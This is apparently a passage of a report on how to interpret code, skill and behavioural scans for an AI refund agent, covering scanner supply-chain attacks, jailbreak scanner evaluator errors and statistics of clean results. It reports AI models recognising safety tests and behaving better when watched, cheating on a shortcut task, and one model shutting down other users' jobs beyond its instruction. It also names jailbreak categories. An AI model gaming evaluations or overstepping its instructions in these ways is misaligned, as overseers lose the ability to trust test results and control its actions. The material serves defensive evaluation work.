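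Since every skill in the comparison was harmful, the table does not measure false positives. Mecca and colleagues tested for them separately by running SkillSecurer on 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal. It flagged 45 of them, with 87 findings in total. Three experts reviewed each finding, and a majority upheld 74. Many of the "normal" skills apparently had real weaknesses, though none looked malicious.

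If the courier skill fetches instructions from a web page, whoever controls that page can change them after a clean scan. The scanner also has no rule for which customers' parcels the agent may look up.

Acting on a scan's finding doesn't always remove the risk. Mecca and colleagues attacked five flagged public skills in a controlled setting, with six models running the agent. The attacks succeeded in 13 of 30 runs before the researchers repaired the skills and in 3 of 30 afterwards. For one skill, the repair added a warning to the troubleshooting section, but two of the models went straight to the risky step without reading the warning.

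### Why a count of findings doesn't measure safety

Reports often begin with the total number of findings, but a small total isn't necessarily good news because it depends partly on the scanner and on which findings are counted. In *SkillMutator*, Kim, Song and Shin (2026) ran several scanners on the same 17 unmodified skills from Anthropic's official collection. One scanner, skill-security-scan, produced 309 findings, and Snyk Agent Scan produced 6. The difference came entirely from the tools and from how the researchers counted, since they included only high-severity findings in the 6 but findings of any severity in the 309. A single skill accounted for 190 of the 309, so a team could have cut its total by more than 60% by leaving that skill out.

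Tools also differ in whether they report one problem several times or group several detections into one alert. In Mecca and colleagues' comparison, SkillSpector with Sonnet reported the same passage more than once in 173 of the 179 generated skills that it flagged, because one instruction could break several of its rules. In Sun and colleagues' test, Burp Suite grouped 91 separate detections into about 30 alerts in its report, but the lower count did not mean that the applications were safer.

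One broad rule can account for most of the items a scanner flags. Mecca and colleagues also collected published scan results for 954 popular skills. Snyk's scanner had flagged 326 skills, 263 of them under a rule about reading outside content, which a skill for summarising web pages has to do. Without that rule and another broad one about external dependencies, only 61 skills would still have been flagged.

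A scanner can report more findings and still detect less. On the Skill-Inject skills, Cisco's scanner with Sonnet produced 673 findings and caught about 79% of the planted changes, while SkillSecurer produced 199 and caught all of them. A falling total can also mislead. If the refund agent's code scan goes from 40 findings in March to none in April, the developers may have fixed 40 flaws, or somebody may have switched off a noisy rule. The reviewer needs to see what happened to each finding, along with any change in the tool's version and rules.

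### Scanners as a source of risk

A scanner is software too, and it often runs automatically with access to a company's code and passwords. In March 2026, attackers exploited this by tampering with Trivy, a popular open-source scanner that checks software packages for known flaws. The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (2026) reports that this was the second attack on Trivy within about a month. In the first, an automated program stole an access token and used it to take over the project's online repository.

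Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials after the first attack but missed some. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* reports that on 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected almost all the version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy in automated build systems, so that a request for a familiar version fetched malicious code. Aqua contained the attack about three hours later. Three days after that, two more tampered copies appeared on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026). There was no sign that the attack affected Aqua's commercial products.

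The malicious version of Trivy ran the real scanner alongside code that stole passwords and keys, so a company could have received a normal-looking clean report while the tool copied its credentials. Researchers at the security company Socket advised Trivy's users to treat recent scans as potentially compromised.

The damage spread to software that AI systems use. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to language models, and its build system installed the tampered Trivy automatically. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that two malicious versions of LiteLLM followed and stayed online for 40 minutes. The figure of 2,500 organisations is an estimate by the security company CloudSEK, which reconstructed who might have been exposed and cautions that the estimate needs independent verification. A dependency scan during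 those 40 minutes would presumably have reported no problem, because nobody had yet listed the new versions as dangerous.

The shop can limit this risk by giving each scanner access only to what it needs. A dependency scanner, for example, shouldn't have the password to the orders database. The shop can also identify the scanner by its hash instead of its version label, because the attackers were able to redirect the label. If the release record includes that hash, the reviewer can later find which approvals relied on a tampered tool and order those scans again.

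## Reading scans of model behaviour

The refund agent's fourth report comes from the behavioural scan. Suppose the shop reruns that scan too, with prompt version 14 and with both tools connected to a dummy payment system. The new report gives an attack success rate of 2%. The company blocks a release only above 5%, so the report is clean. How much the 2% should reassure the reviewer depends on which attacks the scanner tried and how it measured whether each one worked.

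### From attack prompts to a percentage

A behavioural scan usually starts with a stored set of attack prompts. One prompt might tell the model to play a character who has no rules, and another might hide a forbidden request in encoded text. The evaluator labels each prompt and the model's response to it with 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the labels:

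ASR(E) = (1/N) × [E(x₁, M(x₁)) + E(x₂, M(x₂)) + … + E(x_N, M(x_N))]

Here N is the number of attacks, x₁ is the first prompt, M(x₁) is the model's response to it, and E is the evaluator. Since the formula contains both M and E, a different evaluator can produce a different rate from the same responses.

A rule-based evaluator looks for fixed text, such as a list of common refusal phrases. It takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same label to the same response. A model-based evaluator sends the prompt and the response to a language model, with instructions for judging whether the attack worked.

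Suppose the shop's scan uses a rule-based evaluator that treats any response containing "sorry" as a refusal. If the agent writes "I'm sorry you had to wait, and I've approved your refund" to someone who is owed nothing, the evaluator labels the attack as failed. If the agent writes "Please log in to the account that placed the order", the evaluator labels the attack as successful, because this good reply contains no refusal phrase. In a scan of 200 attacks, a success rate of 2% means four successes. If the evaluator had also missed 20 successful attacks because of the word "sorry", the true rate would be 12%, and the gate should have blocked the release.

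### How much the evaluator matters

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. About 82% of Garak's built-in evaluators are rule-based. The researchers ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category and scanned each model three times, which produced about 23,000 responses.

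Garak's default evaluators and Grok 4.1, a general-purpose language model given general instructions, each labelled the responses. Their labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those. The disagreement was 97% in the "Misleading" category, where the prompts are meant to make the model go along with false claims, but only 1.3% in the "Continuation" category.

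A disagreement shows that one of the two labels is wrong, but not which one. Erez and colleagues therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses without seeing the earlier labels, and treated its answers as correct. By that standard, the default evaluators were 72% accurate across the 22 categories and Grok was 89%. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | What the attack tries to do | Default evaluator | Grok 4.1 |
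|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Make the model support a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Make it write malicious software | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Make its output break down through repetition | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| DAN | Make it play a character with no rules | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Encoding | Hide a request in encoded text | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Topic | Draw it into controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |
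| Leak Replay | Make it repeat text from its training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | Break its rules with automatically refined prompts | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The default evaluators were more accurate than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including Leak Replay and TAP. A text match probably suits Leak Replay, where success means reproducing a particular known passage. Neither evaluator did well in the Topic category. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both score poorly, the definition of a successful attack may be unclear.

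The overall averages also obscure how much of the problem lies in the first three categories in the table. Without those categories, the default evaluators would average about 81% and Grok about 88%. A reviewer therefore learns more from knowing which evaluator labelled each category than from the scanner's overall accuracy. An organisation worried about malicious code would have good reason to distrust a MalwareGen result from the default evaluator, whatever the scanner's average.

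Better evaluators cost little in this test. Using Grok for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the researchers replaced 17 of the evaluators. Combining three models by majority vote gave 88.1%, slightly worse than Grok alone.

The study's weak point is its reference labels, which came from another language model, GPT-5.2. To check them, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. That sample averages only eight responses per category, so it gives little evidence about any single one. GPT-5.2 and Grok might also judge responses in similar ways that a person would not, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same family as the model they assess. Grok and GPT-5.2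 at least come from different companies.

The results also contain a small inconsistency. The accuracy table for the 22 categories includes Snowball, where both evaluators matched the reference labels at least 99% of the time. They can't have disagreed on more than 2% of those responses, so Snowball shouldn't have crossed the 5% threshold. The count of 22 may be one or two too high, which would hardly change the conclusion.

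### Errors that hide attacks and errors that invent them

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) made an earlier comparison in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, running four scanners against four models with about 5,000 attack prompts. The scanners were Garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard. The researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand and found notable evaluator errors in all four tools. Garak's evaluators had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. The researchers left out responses with ambiguous outcomes, so the error rate on a scan's full output is probably higher.

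Some of the errors hid successful attacks. One rule-based evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, but the word appeared in the model's statement that it was willing to produce unethical content. Another checked for the text "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon. In a third case, the attack prompt called for two answers, one standard and one without restrictions, and the model refused in the first and complied in the second. A model-based evaluator flagged the harmful information but classified the attack as failed because the response contained a refusal.

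A scan can also report an attack as successful when it failed. Giskard can generate its own safety requirements for the application under test, and in one case it required the model to offer users a way to report problems. When a prompt asked how to hack a school's computers, the model refused, but the evaluator marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't include a way to report problems.

An evaluator's missed attacks and false positives can cancel out in the attack success rate. If it misses ten successful attacks and wrongly counts ten failed ones, the rate is correct, but developers will find nothing to fix in the ten false positives and won't see the ten missed attacks. Erez and colleagues put the uncertainty from the evaluator at up to 33 percentage points either way, a worst case that assumes all the errors in a category go in the same direction. A reviewer who knows how often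 an evaluator makes each kind of error can correct the rate, but scan reports rarely seem to include those figures.

Changing the scanner can change the result even more than changing the evaluator, because the prompts change too. In Brokman and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its own rules) succeeded against GPT-4o 55% of the time with Garak, 48.6% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 7.8% with Giskard. A company that blocks release at 10% would have released the model after a PyRIT or Giskard scan but blocked it after a Garak or CyberSecEval scan. An attack success rate therefore needs to be reported with the scanner's name and version, and a comparison between two models is fair only if both were tested with the same version of the same scanner.

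Garak went from version 0.9 in the earlier study to 0.13 in the later one, but most of its evaluators still match text. The two error rates don't show whether it has become more accurate, because the studies used different attacks, models and reference labels. Both studies found model-based evaluators more reliable overall. The two teams overlap and both work for Fujitsu's research arm, so an independent replication would be valuable.

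### What a fixed set of prompts leaves out

Even with a perfect evaluator, the attack success rate would describe only the prompts the scanner sent. Anyone, including the companies that train models, can download Garak's stored attacks. If those prompts end up in a model's training data, a low rate may show mainly that the model has learned to refuse them. A newly published attack won't be in the set until the scanner's maintainers add it and whoever runs the scans installs the update.

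A scan may also miss attacks in languages other than English. In Brokman and colleagues' comparison, PyRIT and Giskard supported such attacks, while Garak and CyberSecEval did not. Later versions may differ, so a shop that also sells in Poland should look for Polish prompts in the scan report before assuming the scan covers its Polish customers.

Long conversations are harder to add to a scan, even for a well-funded laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes reckless actions by earlier versions of the model. One version, asked to stop a single evaluation job, shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. Anthropic's automated tests could not easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which these actions happened, so they did not show clearly how severe the problem could be. The refund agent's conversations are shorter, but a one-line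 prompt is still very different from a customer arguing for an hour.

The shop's rerun includes the agent's tools, but that helps only if the evaluator reads the record of tool calls as well as the written reply. Otherwise the evaluator would label the attack as failed whenever the agent refused in writing, even if the dummy payment system had recorded a refund.

A general-purpose prompt set also leaves out the shop's own rules, such as the £100 limit. Giskard partly solves this by generating prompts and requirements from a description of the application. These requirements can be wrong, as the school-computer example shows, so someone who knows the refund policy should check them before the scan runs.

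A stored prompt also stays the same whatever the model replies, while a determined customer will try something else. Research has generally found that attacks that adapt to their target succeed more often than fixed prompts, sometimes against defences that had stopped nearly every fixed prompt. The difference depends on the model. PyRIT can have one language model converse with the target until it reaches its goal or a stopping point. In Brokman and colleagues' tests, these conversations succeeded against GPT-4o 45% of the time, compared with 9% for PyRIT's single-message jailbreaks. Against Mistral Small, the single messages did better, at 30% compared with 19%. PyRIT had only 20 prompts for the conversations, so all these figures are rough.

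Adaptive attacks also make the attack success rate harder to interpret. An attacker with fifty attempts will probably succeed more often than one with five, so the rate means little unless the report includes the number of attempts allowed for each attack.

### Models that recognise a test

A scan is informative only if the model treats real customers roughly as it treated the scanner. This becomes less likely if the model can recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that each generation of models gets better at recognising tests. Stronger models more easily notice contradictory replies from tools, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. The shop's dummy payment system could reveal the test if, say, every customer in it had the same address.

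Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested, using a method that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. The descriptions referred to a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite. Recognition appeared in 7.6% of individual turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The model usually wrote nothing about being tested, so a reviewer who read only the transcripts would have missed most of these cases.

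In one test, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to order weapons-grade uranium. In its written reasoning, it discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the descriptions of its internal activity referred to a safety evaluation.

For comparison, Anthropic checked 465 transcripts of real coding work by its own staff. Seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%, showed recognition. The gap between this rate and the rate in tests overstates how well the model tells tests from real use, because the tests contained situations far more dramatic than ordinary coding. Anthropic notes that false recognition might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

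A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. To check whether Mythos Preview did, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition in an early version of the model and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often, and deception rose only slightly. Suppressing unrelated signals had smaller effects or no statistically significant ones. Even with recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Anthropic's two previous models did without any suppression. The tests therefore seem to have made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but not enough to change its ranking against those models.

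Newer figures are higher but measure something different. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A transcript reaches the threshold when internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. That is a stricter condition than considering the possibility of a test, so the 29% and the 43% don't form a trend. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about whether recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, and without that information readers can't tell which way to adjust the test results.

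The measurements may also be too low. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

A small experiment on a related model shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without the line and 53% with it). peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task and calls the result very tentative. Still, it suggests that signs of testing which barely affected one version of a model could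 make a test of the next version badly misleading to a reviewer.

OpenAI's evidence points the other way. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, all six models did worse in the evaluation than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the evaluation measured whether they respected warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

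Models from companies that don't lead the field can also recognise safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research laboratory Neo Research found test recognition in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The shop hosts the refund agent's model itself, and a reviewer can't assume that such a model is too simple to notice a test.

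More realistic tests help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers found that models suspected a test about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, whereas the rates differed in traditional evaluations. But Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models can recognise even a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

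Most of these figures come from tests of how models behave in elaborate scenarios, not from scanners like Garak, so the size of the effect in an ordinary behavioural scan is unclear. It may be small for crude attacks. A customer who pastes a famous jailbreak into a shop's chat window looks just like a scanner, so if signs of a test make the model refuse, it will probably refuse the customer too. A customer who calmly and falsely claims that a parcel arrived broken is a greater danger. If the scan's version of that customer looks artificial, the model may be more careful about the refund during the scan than in deployment.

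## Calculating what a report without findings shows

Suppose the shop's staff also write 300 test conversations in which a customer asks for a refund that the shop doesn't owe. They run each one against the agent and its dummy payment system, and the evaluator counts no wrong refunds. The reviewer can use simple statistics to work out what that result rules out. All the figures for the refund agent in these calculations are made up. A real reviewer would have to measure them or defend a guess.

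### No failures in 300 tests

Let p be the agent's failure rate, the chance that it wrongly pays in a conversation of this kind. It passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who report operations without complications use the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

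For the shop, 3/300 gives an upper bound of 1%. If the true rate were 1%, about one run in 20 would still find nothing. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the reviewer believed before the tests.

The reviewer multiplies the rate by the volume to get failures per month, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for language models in general. If 2,000 customers a month ask for refunds they aren't owed, a 1% rate means 20 wrong refunds, or £2,000 if each is at the £100 limit. The volume must count only unjustified requests, because the tests included no other kind. Lowering the bound to one wrong refund a month would take 6,000 tests without a failure.

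The shop shouldn't enter 20 in its budget as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. For example, if the shop's human staff make 12 such mistakes a month, the shop could compare 12 with 20 and reject a better agent just because it had run too few tests.

A few hundred tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass all 300 tests 74% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same calculation for AI safety benchmarks. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get that result 59% of the time. A few hundred prompts are enough to expose a 1% failure rate, and Kaur, who works at a security company's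 research lab, doesn't conclude that benchmarks are worthless. But people go wrong when they cite the same clean result as evidence about a failure rate of one in 10,000.

### When the evaluator misses failures

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator catches every wrong refund. If it catches only 70%, the rate it can detect is 0.7p, and the bound becomes 3/(0.7 × 300), or about 1.4%, which means up to 29 wrong refunds a month instead of 20.

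Dividing by 0.7 works only if each failure has the same 70% chance of being caught. An evaluator might instead catch every refund over £50 and none below it. The clean run would then provide no evidence about the smaller refunds, however many tests the shop ran.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case in *Catching One in Five*. Their company's agent, much like the shop's, takes food and drink orders over several messages and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. An automated gate flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, which by the rule of three would mean a failure rate of at most 3%. An analyst who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

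The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check. A language model also graded the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220, but the gate didn't use those notes. The conversations over-represented difficult cases, so the number of defects may not be typical. This doesn't make the gate's result more reliable, because a gate that can't detect a type of failure will report zero failures of that type in any sample.

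### Correcting a measured rate

When a scan does find failures, the evaluator can be wrong in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches. Its specificity is the share of correctly handled tests that it marks as correct. If the true failure rate is p, then:

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

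p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the evaluator counts 9 successful attacks out of 200, or 4.5%, just under the shop's 5% gate. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.035/0.69, or 5.1%, which is over the gate. The evaluator probably caught seven of about ten real successes and wrongly counted two of the other 190 attacks as successes.

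The correction can also lower the rate. If the evaluator had counted 4 successes out of 200, the corrected rate would be 1.4% instead of 2%, because about half of those four would be false positives.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two accuracies from a sample of responses that people have also labelled. Its confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both that sample and the tests. The paper treats a correct response as the positive result, so anyone using its formula for a failure rate must swap sensitivity and specificity.

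When failures are rare, a small error in specificity greatly changes the corrected failure rate. If the true specificity in the shop's example were 97% instead of 99%, the measured 4.5% would correspond to 2.2%, well below the gate. The labels therefore need to include plenty of correctly handled tests. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity in one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Its labelling form also showed the evaluator's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. The shop should hide the verdict until the person has decided.

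Human annotators also miss failures. In Zhang and colleagues' work, two annotators separately read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both found. If annotators miss the same failures as the evaluator, the evaluator's measured sensitivity will be higher than its true sensitivity.

An evaluator's accuracy on one model's answers may not carry over to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, this value was 0.38 when an evaluator judged one model's answers and 0.09 when the same evaluator judged another's. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one percentage point in the measured rate into an error of about eleven points. The shop should label a new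 sample whenever it changes the agent's model, and should probably replace an evaluator with a value as low as 0.09.

The correction doesn't work for a scan with no findings. With a measured rate of zero and the shop's accuracies, the formula gives an impossible rate of −1.4%. The result is negative whenever the measured rate is below 1 − specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, sets the corrected rate to zero in such cases. That may be reasonable for estimating an average, but a release reviewer who did the same would be treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety. For a scan with no findings, the rule of three's upper bound of 1.4% is a better figure to use.

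### From a clean report to the chance of a flaw

The rule of three doesn't fit the shop's code scan. A tool that reads 20,000 lines hasn't run 20,000 independent tests, so there is no n to put into the formula. Fuzzing does run a program many times, but practitioners were still asking how much assurance a campaign without findings provides when Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, listed this as a question for researchers to answer. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) takes the view that fuzzing gives little or no evidence about the flaws it hasn't found.

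Bayes' rule offers another approach if the reviewer has some idea of how often the scanner detects serious flaws. The method starts with a prior, the chance of a flaw before the scan, and updates it with the result:

P(flaw | clean) = P(clean | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(clean)

Suppose three of the shop's last ten software projects turned out to have a serious flaw, so the reviewer starts with a 30% estimate that the next one does too. The scanner detects 60% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such projects, 30 would have a serious flaw. The scanner would catch 18 of these and give clean reports to the other 12, as well as to the 70 sound projects. A project with a clean report therefore still has a 12 in 82 chance, or about 15%, of having a serious flaw.

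| Evidence | Flawed projects still in the running | Sound projects | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One clean report | 12 | 70 | 15% |
| Two clean reports, independent scanners | 4.8 | 70 | 6% |
| Two clean reports, same blind spots | 12 | 70 | 15% |

The clean report was useful because it halved the estimated risk, but a reviewer who read it as "no serious flaws" would be wrong for about one in seven such releases. The result also depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 10% would give a 4% risk after a clean report, and a prior of 50% would give 29%. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, likewise built prior assumptions into their formulas for software that passes every test. Three projects out of ten is weak evidence for a prior, so the reviewer should repeat the calculation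 with a low and a high guess and see whether the decision changes.

The detection rate also matters. The rule-based tool Semgrep detected 17.5% of the flaws in RealVuln. If that rate applied to the shop's code and each flawed project had only one flaw, a project with a clean report would have a 26% chance of being flawed.

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost. Under a rule Kaur derives, the shop should release the system only if the odds of a flaw are no higher than the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of releasing a flawed system. If a delay costs £5,000 and a serious flaw £50,000, the odds must be no higher than 1 to 10. After one clean report the odds are 12 to 70, or about 1 to 6, so the shop should test further. After two independent clean reports they are about 1 to 15, which is low enough to release under the rule.

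### Scanners with the same blind spots

The second scanner lowered the risk to 6% because it caught 60% of the flaws that the first one missed. If it has the same blind spots as the first, it misses the flaws in all 12 of those projects, and the chance of a flaw is still 15% after two clean reports.

Two products can easily miss the same flaws. Two dependency scanners may look up versions in the same database, and two behavioural scanners may evaluate responses with the same language model. Two code scanners from rival companies may both lack a rule for checking who owns an order. Most pairs probably overlap only partly in what they miss. If the second scanner caught a fifth of what the first one missed, two clean reports would leave a 12% chance of a flaw.

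Agreement between scanners can also be misleading when it is used to estimate how many flaws they missed. The method comes from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking a sample, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one scanner finds 20 flaws, another finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30 flaws. The scanners have found 25 between them, so by this estimate five remain.

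But if both tools are good at finding the same easy flaws, the overlap might be 14, and the estimate would fall to about 21, almost the number already found. The more blind spots the scanners share, the fewer flaws seem to remain. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* rejects this method for fuzzing, partly because the two "catches" aren't independent and partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. The method also can't produce an estimate from two clean reports, because there are no findings to compare.

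### What happens when the assumptions are false

The monthly figure assumes that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, the 1% bound still holds for conversations like the tests, but the monthly figure is no longer valid. Suppose a tenth of unjustified requests come with a faked photograph of a broken parcel, and none of the tests did. If the agent refunded all of those requests, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%, which is 218 wrong refunds a month.

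Miller and colleagues' formulas let the estimate change with the assumed mix of inputs, but somebody still has to notice the missing photographs. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user messages. The prompts in each set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be more similar to real attacks.

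Attackers cause a further problem because they don't choose inputs at random. Automated tests ran the flawed FFmpeg line five million times, so the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in a million. But someone who works out which video triggers the flaw can make the line fail every time. A customer who finds a wording that persuades the refund agent can also reuse it or post it online, and the failure rate will rise after release.

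**The 1% bound assumes that the results are independent.** If they aren't, the bound is too low. Suppose the staff wrote 30 basic conversations and made ten versions of each by changing names and products. Kaur uses a standard approximation that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 tests count as 158, and the bound rises to 1.9%. If all ten versions always pass or fail together, the shop has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is 10%. Kaur also counts it as one test when a tester tries a hundred wordings in a row, adapting each to the last reply.

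Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a similar problem in a nuclear plant's protection system. Their model includes λ, the chance that a failure comes directly after another failure:

P(no failures) = (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

With independent tests, λ equals p and the formula becomes (1 − p)ⁿ again. If the refund agent's failure rate is 1% and λ is 0.5, it passes all 300 tests 22% of the time, compared with 5% if the tests are independent. If λ is 1, it passes every test 99% of the time, however many tests the shop runs.

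Salako and Zhao suggest two reasons why results might be correlated like this. The tests could all be too easy, or the evaluator could be wrong in a way that hides every failure. An assessor who allows for such correlation and assumes the worst will gain confidence from the first clean tests. But after a very long clean run, that confidence falls towards zero, because a problem with the testing has become the more plausible explanation.

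**The Bayes calculation assumes that the scan can detect the flaw in question.** If it can't, the result is wrong for that flaw. Suppose that each of the 30 flawed projects has one flaw, which is a missing ownership check in 10 of them and something else in the other 20. The scanner catches 18 of the other flaws and none of the missing checks, so it still catches 60% of the total. After a clean report, the chance of some serious flaw falls from 30% to 15%, as before. But the chance of a missing ownership check rises slightly, from 10 in 100 to 10 in 82, because the scan has removed only projects with other flaws. The reviewer should therefore do the calculation separately for each important row of the coverage map.

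### Planting flaws to measure the scanner

The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to find, and published rates were measured on other people's software. NIST (2023) reports on tests of code scanners with both injected and existing bugs, and advises potential users to try the tools on their own code base first.

The shop can do this by copying the refund agent's code and asking a developer who doesn't manage the scanner to plant, say, 20 flaws of the kinds on the coverage map. Each flaw has to be real, which the developer can confirm by triggering it. The developer should also add some harmless code that looks dangerous, to measure false positives. The team then runs the scanner with the same version and settings as in the release review, and counts a flaw as caught only if a finding points to it. Afterwards the team deletes the copy so the planted flaws can't reach customers.

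A behavioural scan needs a slightly different test. The shop could prompt the agent to approve every refund, then run the 300 conversations again. If the report still shows no failures, something is wrong with the evaluator or its connection to the gate. This test would probably have exposed the faulty gate in Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent within an hour. Kaur calls a deliberately unsafe reference like this a positive control, and notes that AI laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

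Suppose the code scanner catches 12 of the 20 planted flaws, which gives the 60% used in the Bayes calculation. With only 20 flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the 15% chance of a serious flaw after a clean report could be anywhere from 9% to 21%. Even a scanner that caught all 20 might miss up to 14% of similar flaws.

The list of missed flaws is more useful than the total. If the scanner caught all 12 exposed passwords and none of the 8 missing ownership checks, its 60% average doesn't describe how well it detects either kind of flaw. Running a second scanner on the same copy would show whether both miss the same flaws. If each catches 60% and their misses are independent, about 3 of the 20 flaws should escape both. If both miss the same 8, the shop is paying for a second scanner that catches none of the flaws the first one missed.

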